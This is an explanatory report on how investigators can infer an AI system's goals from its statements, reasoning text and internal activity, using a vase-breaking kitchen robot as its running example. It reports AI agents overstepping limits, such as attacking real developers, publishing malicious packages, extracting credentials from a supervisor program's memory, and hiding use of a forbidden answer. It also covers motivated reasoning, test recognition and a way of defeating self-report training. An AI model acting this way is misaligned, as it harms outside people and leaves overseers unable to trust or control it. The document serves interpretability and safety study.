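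Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers agreed, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models can also write down a mistake in their working and correct it without mentioning the correction. A right answer may therefore follow steps that do not lead to it.

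*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. At the other extreme, the reasoning is "performative", meaning that the model has already settled on its answer but keeps writing. A robot may well need written steps to plan the order in which to clear a crowded counter, but it probably doesn't need them for a half-second reach for a plate, so the text beside that reach deserves less trust.

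### Training a machine to report itself

Developers can also train a model to admit misconduct. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) gave software agents a tool for reporting their own covert misbehavior. In 45 simulated settings, they instructed an agent to do a user's job while secretly pursuing a second task. They then edited the records of these runs, adding a call to the reporting tool beside every step that served the secret task, and trained the agent on the edited versions.

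The researchers then tested the agents in 15 other settings. For GPT-4.1, successful attacks that went undetected fell from 56 to 6 per cent of runs, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 41 to 9 per cent. The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. They also reported some misconduct that nobody had told them to commit, such as leaking confidential information to a competitor.

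This training makes the agent report its covert misconduct, but it does not change the agent's goals or make it honest in general. The agent may fail to report an act if the network does not represent that act as misconduct. When Lee and colleagues let another model rewrite the instructions to defeat the training, one trick that worked was to describe the secret task as routine compliance. They mention a related OpenAI method called Confessions, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to confess after it answers. It rewards the confession separately from the main answer, so confessing honestly should not lower the model's reward for the task itself.

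In the kitchen, a trained report would be most useful if the robot had knowingly gone against its owner's wishes and hidden the fact. The robot would have nothing to report if it never detected the vase, if a worn elbow caused the breakage, or if it mistook the vase for clutter and removed it on purpose. The owner could take a report seriously, but she couldn't conclude from the lack of one that the breakage was an accident.

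### Robots that write before they move

Some vision-language-action models write text before they move, a method called *embodied chain of thought*. The text can include a plan, the current sub-task and the positions of objects and of the robot's hand, as *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) explains. The network then chooses a movement based on the camera image, the instruction and its own text. Researchers can alter the text to test whether it affects how the arm moves.

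In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tried this with the model DeepThinkVLA and a simulated arm. All ten tabletop tasks used the same scene, so the picture alone did not show which one the user wanted. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's text or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts under each condition and counted how often the arm completed the original task.

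| Instruction | Text the robot acted on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Its own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Text written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot had the same wrong instruction and only its text differed. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points, so the text did affect the arm, but it was not the only influence. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. When the instruction was correct but the text named the wrong object, the robot still did the original task about three-quarters of the time. An investigator who finds "pick up the plate" in the log therefore can't be certain that the arm was going for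 the plate.

The effect also depends on how much of the goal is clear from the scene. In three other sets of tasks, where more of it was clear, swapping names in the robot's text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. If there is only one obvious thing to do on a counter, the robot may do it regardless of what it has written.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, seem at first to contradict this. They used a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA away from false statements while it was writing. The share of correct statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but its success rate hardly changed over 1,509 simulated attempts. In one case the robot wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese when it hadn't, and correcting the text made little difference to its movement.

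The two results are consistent if the arm responds to some words and not others. Karnik and colleagues note that Trinh's team found the network sensitive to the names of objects but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. Changing "grasping the cream cheese" to "approaching the cream cheese" leaves the object the same. So for this model, naming a vase as the thing to pick up would be fairly good evidence of the arm's goal, but the phrase "move carefully past the vase" might have had no influence on its path.

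Experiments on driving models also disagree. Karnik and colleagues describe a case in which a car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 was turning left on a yellow arrow, but the model planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. But in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained other driving models with and without written reasoning and found that leaving it out changed the quality of the planned paths only slightly. Leaving out data on the car's own motion and route lowered the quality much more. They suggest that the reasoning was a by-product of training. An investigator therefore can't assume that findings about one robot's written reasoning apply to another's.

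How a model learned to write its reasoning may explain some of the difference. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) warns that a network trained only to copy examples can learn the style of the reasoning without using it to choose actions, so it adds a stage of training that rewards success at the task. Training by reward doesn't guarantee faithful text either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 driving scenes to compare an Alpamayo model before and after such training. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

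Foutter and colleagues also point out that text can agree with an action at every step without having caused it. If a car changes lanes and its text gives a fallen tree as the reason, they propose removing the tree from the picture. If the tree was the reason, the car should now drive straight on. Similarly, removing the plate, which was the earlier test for a habit, would help check whether a robot that writes "the vase is blocking the plate" is giving its actual reason.

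A robot's written plan can be correct even when its arm does something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot's written plans were 100 per cent correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the network's movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. If the kitchen robot wrote "leave the vase where it is" and then hit the vase, the sentence could accurately record its plan without explaining the collision.

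The log may also lag behind the arm's movements. To save time, some robots move while still writing their next piece of reasoning, and *Fast ECoT* (2025) found that movements generally depended less on the reasoning when robots worked this way. Other robots train with written reasoning but produce none in use, so there is no reasoning to read after an accident.

### When the planner did not move the arm

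A language-model planner chooses the steps of a task but not the path of the robot's arm. *RoboThink* (2026) notes that when a second network moves the arm, the planner communicates with that network only through instructions in words.

Suppose the planner's command was "pick up the plate", and the forearm hit the vase as the arm reached for it. When the owner asks why, the planner has her instruction, its own list of commands and perhaps a picture of broken glass. Unless the designers added a return channel, it has no record of how the other network chose the arm's path. It may still reply, "The vase was in the way, so I moved it." This is a guess based on much the same evidence as the guest has, though the word "I" makes it sound like a memory.

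The lower network might have pushed the vase to clear a route or swept it aside out of habit, or the elbow might have slipped. The planner would receive the same commands and the same picture in all three cases, so its probability of giving any particular answer would be the same in each. Its explanation therefore fails Lindsey's grounding condition and should not change the odds of the three causes. Better introspection would not help, because the cause was outside the planner.

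The planner can still give useful evidence about its own actions. It may have ordered the arm to remove the vase, or received a collision warning and repeated the command. The investigator can check both against the robot's logs. If the lower network sent back an estimate of the risk to the vase, she should read the number herself instead of relying on the planner's description.

### How far testimony should move the odds

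Earlier, the odds were 1 to 5 that the robot was trying to break vases rather than hitting them because of a blind spot. Suppose it says that it didn't see the vase. If a robot with a blind spot would say so 80 per cent of the time and a vase-breaker 60 per cent, the odds fall only to 3 to 20. Suppose instead that the log contains "push the vase off the counter", written a second before the arm moved. If a vase-breaker would write that half the time and a robot that couldn't see the vase only 1 per cent of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 5 to 10 to 1.

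These percentages are invented, but they show why one statement is stronger evidence than the other. Almost any robot could produce the denial, but the earlier sentence names an object that one of the two robots couldn't see. That sentence still doesn't show whether the robot wanted broken glass or a clear counter, and it is weaker evidence if editing such sentences doesn't change the arm's path.

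Testimony should also count for more when it includes a detail that the investigator can check and that the machine could not have learned from her question. If the robot says its left camera lost the picture for two seconds, and the camera's log shows the gap, its account of the accident becomes more credible. The account should count for less if it changes when she rephrases the question, or if it conflicts with what the machine did. The UK AI Security Institute found such a conflict between an AI system's statements and its actions. In such cases, the investigator should go by the actions or try to read the network's internal activity directly.

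The manufacturer could replace the invented percentages with measured ones. Its engineers could take the two spare robots from the trial suggested earlier, the vase-breaker and the one with a blind spot, and let each break a few dozen vases. They could ask the robot why each time and count how often it says "I did not see it," as the owner's robot did. If both robots give that answer equally often, the owner can disregard it from her own.

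## Looking for goals inside the trained network

The network that controls the robot's arm turns a camera picture of the counter into joint movements in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activity*, and passes it to the next. If the robot was trying to break a vase, some of those numbers should differ from what they would be if it was only reaching for a plate. The robot may be unable to describe this activity, but an engineer with a copy of the network can record all of the numbers and change them.

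### Reading and changing

The usual first step is to train a probe. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the network's activity contains information about the vase. She records the activity in a few thousand kitchen scenes, labels each scene by whether it contained a vase, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activity. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the recorded activity by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe is usually right about new scenes, the activity contains information about the vase.

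The network may not use the information a probe finds. A picture with a vase differs from a picture without one, and that difference can persist through many layers without affecting the arm. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models. A linear probe of a robot's internal activity could identify the kind of instruction the robot had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet the robots often did much the same thing whatever the instruction was. When the researchers told the model π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A probe reading alone therefore shows only a correlation, and the engineer has to change the activity to find out whether the arm depends on it.

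She can do this by *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another, or by *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers, as Lindsey did with the pattern for "bread". If she replaces the activity for "vase on the left" with that for "vase on the right" and the arm then swings right, the robot was using that activity to aim.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward. Its designers had given it no explicit model of the game's rules for trying out moves, but it played as if it planned ahead.

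Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers. They also trained probes on the picture of the board alone. These should have done about as well if a simple probe could compute the plan from the board, but they did far worse.

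The readings for all the squares together formed routes from the boxes to the targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The agent's routes became more accurate while the researchers made it stand still for five steps.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along it, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The probe's score for an answer *k* is the product of its weights *w* and the activity *g*, so adding the weights to the activity always raises that score:

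$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+w_k\cdot w_k$$

The last term can't be negative, so the probe must give a higher score, but the agent need not do anything different. When the researchers changed the network's last layer, the agent did walk the long way round in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. In levels where the agent had to choose between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. In the examples they show, the researchers could also use the probe to read a new route from the altered network, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan and wasn't just avoiding certain squares.

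In the earlier example, one robot pushed a vase because it had computed that this would open a route, and another pushed it out of habit. The Sokoban network's activity suggests that it resembles the first robot, even though nobody built a search into it. An engineer who looked only at its design would probably have grouped it with the second. However, plans are unusually easy to look for in Sokoban, because the network receives the whole board as input and keeps separate numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where a plan would be. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

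### A wrong map or a different goal

A robot that hits a vase may have been aiming at it, or may have had the vase in the wrong place on its internal map. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities for GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys in text mazes. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal activations whether each square held the model itself, the exit, a wall or open floor. In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe was right about 39.1 per cent of squares. A larger probe, which could combine the activations in more complicated ways, was right about 75.7 per cent. The resulting map was imprecise, but even in the largest mazes it put the exit less than two squares from its true position on average.

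The researchers then checked the model's mistaken moves against the maze that the probe had read from the model. On average, 57.9 per cent of them would have been correct in that maze. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map and are not evidence against the model having the goal of reaching the exit. Some of these moves must have fitted the decoded maze by luck, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the exit. The share that fitted fell from 88.4 per cent in fairly open mazes to 37.4 per cent in the most crowded ones.

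An investigator could make the same comparison in the kitchen. If the robot's map put the vase ten centimetres behind its real position, and the arm's path would have missed a vase there, the collision is poor evidence that the robot had the goal of hitting it.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. After the model had reasoned, the best probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the activity contained fairly clear information about the next move and weak information about a longer plan.

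Changing the activity was less successful. The researchers copied in activity from mazes where the exit or the agent was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activity at the text of the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so it does little to locate a goal. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link between the information their probes decoded and the model's behavior.

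One reason for such failures is that a network may hold the same information in many places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The choice depended partly on distances, such as how far the network was from the cheese, so it seemed to have two goals and to follow each in different circumstances.

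Mini and colleagues found 11 sets of numbers halfway through the network that tracked the cheese. When they changed one number out of 32,768, the agent often headed for the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of their edits, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

With this kind of redundancy, the engineer learns more from an experiment that changes the robot's behavior than from one that doesn't. If changing a few numbers in the network redirects the arm, she knows those numbers matter, even if she has missed others that do the same job. If the arm moves as before, the rest of the network may have compensated for the change. She would have to find and alter the other copies before concluding that the vase played no part in the robot's goals.

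### How far the robot studies reach

Researchers began applying these methods to vision-language-action models in about 2025, starting with movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found patterns of activity linked to speed and direction, and used them to change the behaviour of simulated robots and a real arm. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used linear probes to read information about the robot's state and actions, and steered its behaviour without retraining the model. According to Grant and colleagues, this steering could change both how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose.

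To find out whether such a model aims at an object or at a place, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it over the activity during a second. In simulation, the robot followed the path of the first task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, even though the scene and the instruction were new. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the hand went to where the object had been, and it closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

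Grant and colleagues conclude that the robot's activity encodes a movement tied to fixed coordinates, which could explain why such robots often fail when somebody shifts an object slightly. If so, a kitchen robot that seems to be reaching for the vase may be reaching for a spot where vases used to stand. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the figures. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, close to the output, so they may have been replaying something very like the finished movement. Without the recording, the real arm went to the object's new position. The effect was also much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 and 57.0 per cent.

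Another of their experiments comes closer to finding a goal. Several of these models, like Helix, have one part for interpreting the scene and another for generating movement. The researchers gave the robot no instruction and edited the first part's activity at the positions where an instruction would go. In four of the five models, the robot again chose the right task. Random edits of the same size didn't have this effect, and neither did edits taken from the wrong task.

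Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how the movement-generating part uses instructions. They altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded moments of robot tasks, then used patching to see where in the network the change affected the predicted movement. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a strong effect on both π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. Trinh's team had found almost the reverse for DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning, where object names mattered and spatial terms did not, so an investigator can't assume either result holds for her own robot. Wulff and Cangelosi also point out that their method can show that words influence the movement but can't show whether the robot has understood them.

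A "goal" in all this work is one of the tasks that the robot has practised, such as putting the soup in the basket. This is an advance on speed and direction, because the engineer can find and change what selects the task. But it covers only what somebody trained the robot to do, so it would leave out a goal that nobody intended, such as seeking out broken glass.

### Represented, predicted, sought

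To show from the inside that the robot meant to break the vase, an engineer would need three separate findings.

She would first have to show that the network *represented* breakage, meaning that its activity differed between a whole vase and a broken one. She could test this by training a probe on pictures of both. If the probe worked, she would know that the network can detect broken glass in the camera image, but so can the network of a robot that has learned to sweep it up carefully.

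The second finding is that the network *predicted* the breakage. To establish this, she needs activity recorded before the arm moved, labelled by whether the vase then broke. If that activity contains the vase's position and the arm's planned path, a large enough probe can calculate that they will meet even if the network never did. She should therefore keep the probe small and compare it with one given only the position and the path, as Bush and colleagues compared theirs with probes given only the board. Arghal and colleagues used probes of several sizes for a similar reason. If their probes had been solving the maze themselves, the largest should have done best, but it did not.

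Even if the robot predicted that the vase would break, it may not have been trying to break it. To test this, she can alter the network's activity so that it predicts the vase will survive the fast swing, then see what the arm does. If the robot wanted the vase broken, it no longer has a reason to swing fast and should try something else, but if it foresaw the breakage and had no interest in it, it should swing exactly as before. This is Ward and colleagues' test of intention, except that the engineer changes what the robot expects instead of changing the kitchen.

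| Explanation | Does the network register the vase? | Does it predict the breakage? | What happens if it predicts that the vase will survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase was the end | Yes | Yes | Arm abandons the swing |
| Pushing it aside was a means | Yes | Perhaps | Same swing, unless it also predicts that the route will stay blocked |
| Foreseen side effect | Yes | Yes | Same swing |
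| Unforeseen side effect, vase hidden | No | No | No prediction to change |
| Worn elbow | Yes | No, it predicts a miss | No prediction to change |
| Copied habit of sweeping vases aside | Yes | No | No prediction to change |

The table would help distinguish two robots that we could not tell apart by rerunning them. One foresaw that the vase would break and carried on, while the other had never learned to register vases in training. A probe for the vase should succeed only on the first.

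The engineer can't stop once she has found activity that represents the vase and affects the arm, because a robot whose sweep is a copied habit would have such activity too. The sight of a vase sets off that robot's sweep, so erasing the vase from its activity would stop the movement. She would have found what triggers the movement, but no outcome that the movement was for. Mini and colleagues' edits have a similar limit. They show that the cheese's position steers the agent, but leave open whether the agent represents reaching the cheese as an outcome.

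Nobody appears to have run this set of tests on a household robot. The third test is the hardest, because the engineer would have to change a prediction without changing the network's representation of the vase, the arm or the plate.

### Activity during aggressive acts

A probe can only detect what someone thought to look for. If the engineer trains one to detect breakage but the robot was after the flash of light from falling glass, she will miss the robot's goal. Anthropic used a method that depends less on guessing, the *sparse autoencoder*, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report released with that language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a short list of *features* from a large stock. People don't choose the features in advance, but they name each one afterwards by looking at the texts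 that activate it most strongly, which still involves guessing.

The researchers examined early versions of the model that had gone too far in pursuing a user's goals. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the work with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it explained this, the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

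A feature for unsafe or risky code was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory. Features for persisting after failure and finding another method were also active. Anthropic says the evidence suggests the model had some awareness that the acts were unsafe, but does not clearly show that it knew they were wrong. The company speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk. In the terms used for the vase, the model represented the danger, and its goal was probably the signed work.

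Steering experiments give a reason not to read a feature's name as a motive. When the researchers strengthened the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model searched for credentials less, often because it stopped and refused. When they weakened the feature, the model also searched less, but it carried on with the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature makes the risky idea more available at low strength and triggers a refusal at high strength. So if an engineer strengthened a robot's "breaking glass" feature and the robot froze, the feature could still have contributed to the accident. To find out, she would need to try several strengths in both directions.

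Other results were just as hard to guess from the patterns' names. Patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Patterns linked to frustration or paranoia made such actions less likely, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. The names describe the texts the researchers used to derive the patterns and don't imply that the model feels anything.

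One case resembles the question about the vase more closely. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The researchers found no worrying features active while it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this part was an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active, and the model used the answer and hid that it had done so. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had planned the whole thing. The lack of worrying features during the search is weaker evidence than the later activity, though, because the researchers could have missed a feature they hadn't identified.

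The "unsafe code" feature and the drive to finish were active at the same time, another sign that one network can contain conflicting drives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a more extreme possibility, in which one part of a network produces an act while another represents disapproval of it. The engineer can measure each drive separately. If weakening the drive to finish stops the search for credentials and weakening another drive doesn't, she knows to retrain the drive to finish.

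One problem with reruns is that a machine may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic also used internal activity to check for this. It trained a version of the model to describe its own activity patterns in words. In simulated audits, the descriptions contained signs that the model took the situation for a test in 7.6 per cent of its turns, and in most of those it had not said so. In records of real use inside the company, they did so in about 0.3 per cent. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, and a separate probe for the same thing agreed with them only weakly.

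### Goals that somebody planted

Nobody knows what goal the robot in the kitchen had, so nobody can check the engineer's answer. Researchers have tried to get round this by hiding a goal in a machine and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search for a hidden objective in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the exercise to 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and then trained not to disclose it.

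The investigator was an AI agent. It questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools for inspecting the network's internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, and sparse autoencoders gave little help on any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up relevant evidence, the agent sometimes ignored it, lost it among irrelevant readings or failed to form a hypothesis from it.

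This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a goal straight from a network, but it applies only partly to robots. The successful tools all got the suspect model to write, which a network that outputs joint movements can't do. Instead of asking such a robot varied questions, an investigator could test it in varied kitchens. Ten guesses is also generous. The list of explanations for the broken vase had only six entries, so an investigator with ten guesses would almost certainly name the right one.

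A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arose on its own. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all once those models had also received the stronger training against confession. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with planted biases. Investigators who could only question a model succeeded more often when it stated its bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

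The robot's manufacturer would face the same difficulty with its two spare robots. Its engineers could check that their probes found "break the vase" in the robot trained to go after vases and not in the one with the blind spot. But if they had trained the vase-breaker by showing it thousands of smashed vases in a week, the goal might be far easier to detect in its network's activity than in a robot that had picked it up by accident on a recycling job. For a harder test, they could train several vase-breakers in different ways, including some that learned to smash glass as a small part of another job, and count how many the probes missed.

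## Investigations of real harm by autonomous systems

After a real accident, investigators have no planted goal to check their conclusions against. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during security tests. The agents were language models using computers, not robots, but their investigators faced the same question as the owner of the vase. Unlike her, they had a nearly complete record of what each agent wrote and did and, in some cases, a working copy of the model to rerun.

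### A stranger's software project

AISI tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. In late July it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

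In the most serious run, the intended methods failed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then wrongly assumed that an unrelated project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, belonged to the system it had to break into. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm. The targets were real people with no connection to the exercise, but the model described them as "personas", as though the organisers had invented them.

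*If we had a misalignment warning shot* would count the attack as a mistake if Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was fictional, and as misalignment if it knew the maintainer was real. AISI's own investigators, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tried to find out which was the case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

### Editing the notes

A task this long produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and used it for the same kind of intervention test as the kitchen reruns. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, including that the exercise's instructions never named the maintainer, that the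 maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

They had the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the responses of the websites and programs the model tried to use. They ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

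With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications.

The investigators then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but any rate in that range is worrying when the attack is explicitly prohibited. The order did prevent the attack in the other 22 runs, whereas none of the 16 clarifications about the situation had prevented it. The clarifications had changed only how the model described the attack.

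Two details of the summary complicate this result. It still contained a ranked list of next steps that included the attack, so the model may have given its earlier plan more weight than the new facts. One of the 16 clarifications was that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 carried on anyway, which might suggest a habit, like that of a robot that still sweeps the vase aside when there is no plate behind it. But when Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn, it said more and more often that the attack would help it solve the exercise. It seems to have kept its goal and dismissed the evidence that the attack was useless.

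Other models also acted against their own answers. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked even though, when asked, they answered that doing so in that situation would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question was asked. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, clearly acted against their answers.

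### Bad arguments on one side

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that an AI agent was playing the maintainer. But human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, and it should not change the model's estimate. Another argument was that the organisers would never make an exercise depend on attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This is circular, because it assumes that the organisers wanted the attack. Occasionally the model even treated independent sources agreeing on the date as a sign of an elaborate simulation.

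The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It used more of them as the attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. It classified the new evidence as counting against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and as supporting a link in one.

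Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in a form of *motivated reasoning*, meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task in an acceptable way. They think its motive was most likely completing the assigned task, but say this is difficult to analyse. They hypothesise that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks.

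The fact that the bad arguments were all on one side is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so a model could reach that conclusion using good arguments, and bad arguments would tend to favour the wrong answer even if the model had no motive. A better test would use a simulated target and let the model continue only if it wrongly concluded that the target was real. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments that the target was real, the case for a motive would be much stronger. The increase in bad arguments during the attack is harder to explain without a motive.

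The investigators also acknowledge that they studied only cybersecurity exercises, had no information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and relied heavily on chains of thought and answers from the models they were investigating.

To measure how common the behaviour was, the investigators built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six ranged from 0 to 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, which doesn't show that it had learned to avoid harm. Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the investigators could not tell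 how much the models had improved.

### How Anthropic revised its own account

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own tests. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what its model said it believed.

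The most serious case was another run of Mythos 5, in an exercise whose instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model generally described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original instructions gave the model a reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies never saw those instructions.

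A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might, but it hardly ever did so by the time it published. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent, against 13 per cent otherwise). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

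Reminders of the exercise's limits soon lost much of their effect. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

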